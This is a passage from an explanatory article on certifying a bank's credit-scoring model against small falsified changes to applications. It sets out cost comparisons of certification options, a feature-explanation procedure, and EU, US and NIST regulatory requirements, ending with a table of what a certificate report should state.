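| Cost of running the verifier | £1,000 a month |

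Overall coverage is 95%. If the 100 dishonest applicants are typical of those the model rejects, and each finds a change that gets them approved whenever one exists, ten of them get a loan. Without a certificate, the bank loses £50,000 a month.

If the bank pays for a population-level certificate (an estimate of coverage) and changes nothing else, the same ten applicants succeed and the bank's costs rise to £51,000.

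With a per-input check, the bank needs to review only approvals that lack a certificate. An altered application costs the bank nothing if the model still rejects it. If the model wrongly approves it, the approval can't have a certificate, because the change is at most r. Staff therefore review the 300 uncovered approvals of honest applicants and the ten altered ones, which costs £6,200. They miss two of the ten, which costs another £10,000. Including the cost of the verifier, the total is £17,200. Because the bank doesn't review rejections, an attacker also can't get a second chance by forcing a review of a rejected application.

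The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | No certificate | Population certificate | Per-input check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | £50,000 | £51,000 | £17,200 |
| 10 dishonest applicants instead of 100 | £5,000 | £6,000 | £8,020 |
| A review costs £150 | £50,000 | £51,000 | £57,500 |
| A broker recruits 100 applicants who are all uncovered | £500,000 | £501,000 | £109,000 |
| The ten successful applicants move further than r and get certified approvals | £50,000 | £51,000 | £57,000 |

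The check is worth its cost if there are more than about 18 dishonest applicants a month, or if there are 100 and a review costs less than about £126. It costs more than it saves whenever dishonest applicants can easily exceed the radius. A bank that doesn't know how much applicants exaggerate therefore can't choose between the columns based on coverage alone.

The population certificate is never the best option in this table because it never changes a decision. Suppose instead that the bank doesn't know how many of the 100 attacks would succeed, so it reviews every approval to be safe. Those reviews cost £170,200 a month, including losses from the two attacks that staff miss. If the bank stops them because of the certificate, it saves £119,200. But the bank needs the figure for rejected applicants, because the 500 uncovered applications across all applicants could include all 100 dishonest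 ones.

The bank could also use population certificates to choose between models. A model that left only 5% of rejections uncovered would halve the successful attacks and bring the total down to £26,000. But if it also approved five more bad loans a month through ordinary mistakes, those losses would cancel the saving. Five loans in 10,000 applications is a difference in accuracy of only 0.05 percentage points. In slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev gives accuracy and adversarial robustness as an example of aims that an organisation can't maximise together, so it has to set priorities for each use.

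### Cheaper reviews

Staff can also use a verifier to find out which features to look at. Izza and Marques-Silva reject robustness certification as futile but still value the tools behind it because they can explain predictions. Their procedure starts with every feature fixed at its received value, then frees one feature at a time and uses the verifier to check whether the label can now change within the radius. If it can, the procedure fixes that feature again. The features that remain fixed are enough to guarantee the prediction.

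The running example tree labels the input (10.6, 6) as +1, but this label is unstable at an L-infinity radius of 1. Freeing x₁ lets it fall to 9.8, where the label is −1, so x₁ must stay fixed. Freeing x₂ lets it vary only between 5 and 7, which does not change the label. If staff confirm the value of x₁, the approval is safe whatever the applicant did to x₂ within the radius. The lender might then need to check only one payslip instead of a whole file. The procedure needs one verifier call per feature, so it is practical when each call is fast.

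### What the averages leave out

Of the 1,900 honest applicants whom the model rejects, the certificate does not cover 190, so any of them might have been refused a loan because of a small mistake on the form. The bank has no financial reason in this example to review those cases, but a lender that cares about fair treatment, or a regulator, might well think a review worth the £3,800 a month it would cost.

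Expected loss is also a better measure for a lender than for an operator who can't tolerate a single failure. If the lender reviews ten altered applications a month and has a 20% chance of missing each, it misses two a month on average and at least one in 89% of months. It can absorb a £5,000 loss, but the same rate of misses would be unacceptable if one could shut down a power grid.

The model may be safer than human reviewers on this one risk. If reviewers handled all 10,000 applications without the model and missed 20% of the altered ones, 20 dishonest applicants would succeed each month. Ten succeed when the model decides alone, and two when the check is added. So even the uncertified model meets the "at least as safe" principle here, though it might not if applicants find a model easier to probe than a loan officer.

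### What the law and supervisors require

Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which would include an applicant's honest mistake. Backup or fail-safe plans are one accepted way to achieve this, and sending uncertified cases to staff seems to be such a plan. Systems must also resist attacks, with measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article does not set a coverage, radius or distance, but it calls for the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

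The EU AI Act places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, while researchers usually discuss them under robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to reconcile the two vocabularies. For a deployer, a certificate against accidental errors and one against attackers may address different paragraphs of the law, even if the same verifier produced both.

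These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They will apply to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Numerical requirements might still come from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a company can follow to be presumed compliant. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

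William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* explains that scoring individuals' creditworthiness is a high-risk use. A system whose main purpose is to detect fraud is not high-risk, according to the version of that guidance in Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*. A bank may therefore have to meet Article 15 for its credit model but not for its fraud detector, even though the fraud detector faces determined attackers every day.

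In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their guidance to banks on models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it covers tree ensembles but not generative AI. It advises banks to validate models before use, document their limits, compare predictions with real outcomes and monitor performance as conditions change. It contains no enforceable standards, and failing to follow it does not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. Comparing predictions with outcomes would miss weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, which a verifier can find.

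NIST sets no pass mark either. Its taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, only defines attacks and mitigations. NIST is preparing more specific guidance, but for predictive models, the category that includes credit scoring, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (a project that had "AI" in its name until October 2026) offers only an annotated outline from January. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, describes a companion cybersecurity profile that was a preliminary draft at the time.

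None of these rules or guides sets a coverage or a radius, so the deployer has to choose both and defend the choice. A single radius would not suit every model, because features come in different units, but a regulator could require deployers to state and justify the radius they chose.

### What a certificate report must state

European law comes closest to such a requirement in its documentation rules. The European Commission's *Article 13* page says that the instructions for a high-risk system must give the level of robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for specific groups. The Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that this information should be "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements".

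A claim of "95% certified robustness" alone would fall short of that. The table lists what a deployer needs to know before relying on such a claim. The lender's entries are invented.

| What to state | Example | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and the software that runs it | Version 3.2, on the 32-bit scoring server | A retrained or converted model keeps the certificate. |
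| Allowed changes, in original units | Income overstated by up to 25%, time in job by up to one year, nothing else | The certificate covers every small change, including a false answer about home ownership. |
| What the proof establishes | The decision stays the same, right or wrong | Applicants with certified approvals will repay. |
| Where the inputs came from | Random sample of September's applications, none used in training | The figure will hold for next year's applicants. |
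| Coverage, sample size and confidence level | 950 of 1,000 certified, so at least 93.7% at 95% confidence | "95% confidence" means that 95% of applications are stable. |
| Coverage for each decision and group | Rejected applicants: 900 of 1,000 certified, so at least 88.3% at 95% confidence | All applicants have the same protection. |
| Method, time limit and undecided cases | Exact verifier, 10 seconds each, 5 undecided cases counted as uncovered | A prediction that survived an attack has a proof. |
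| Coverage at larger changes | 81% if applicants may overstate by twice as much | Slightly larger changes make little difference. |
| What happens to uncertified cases | Staff review approvals but not rejections | Someone checks every case that the guarantee leaves out. |
| Attacks outside the threat model | Invented applicants, forged employers | A certified model is a secure one. |
| When the bank will measure again | Monthly, and after any retraining | One audit settles the matter. |
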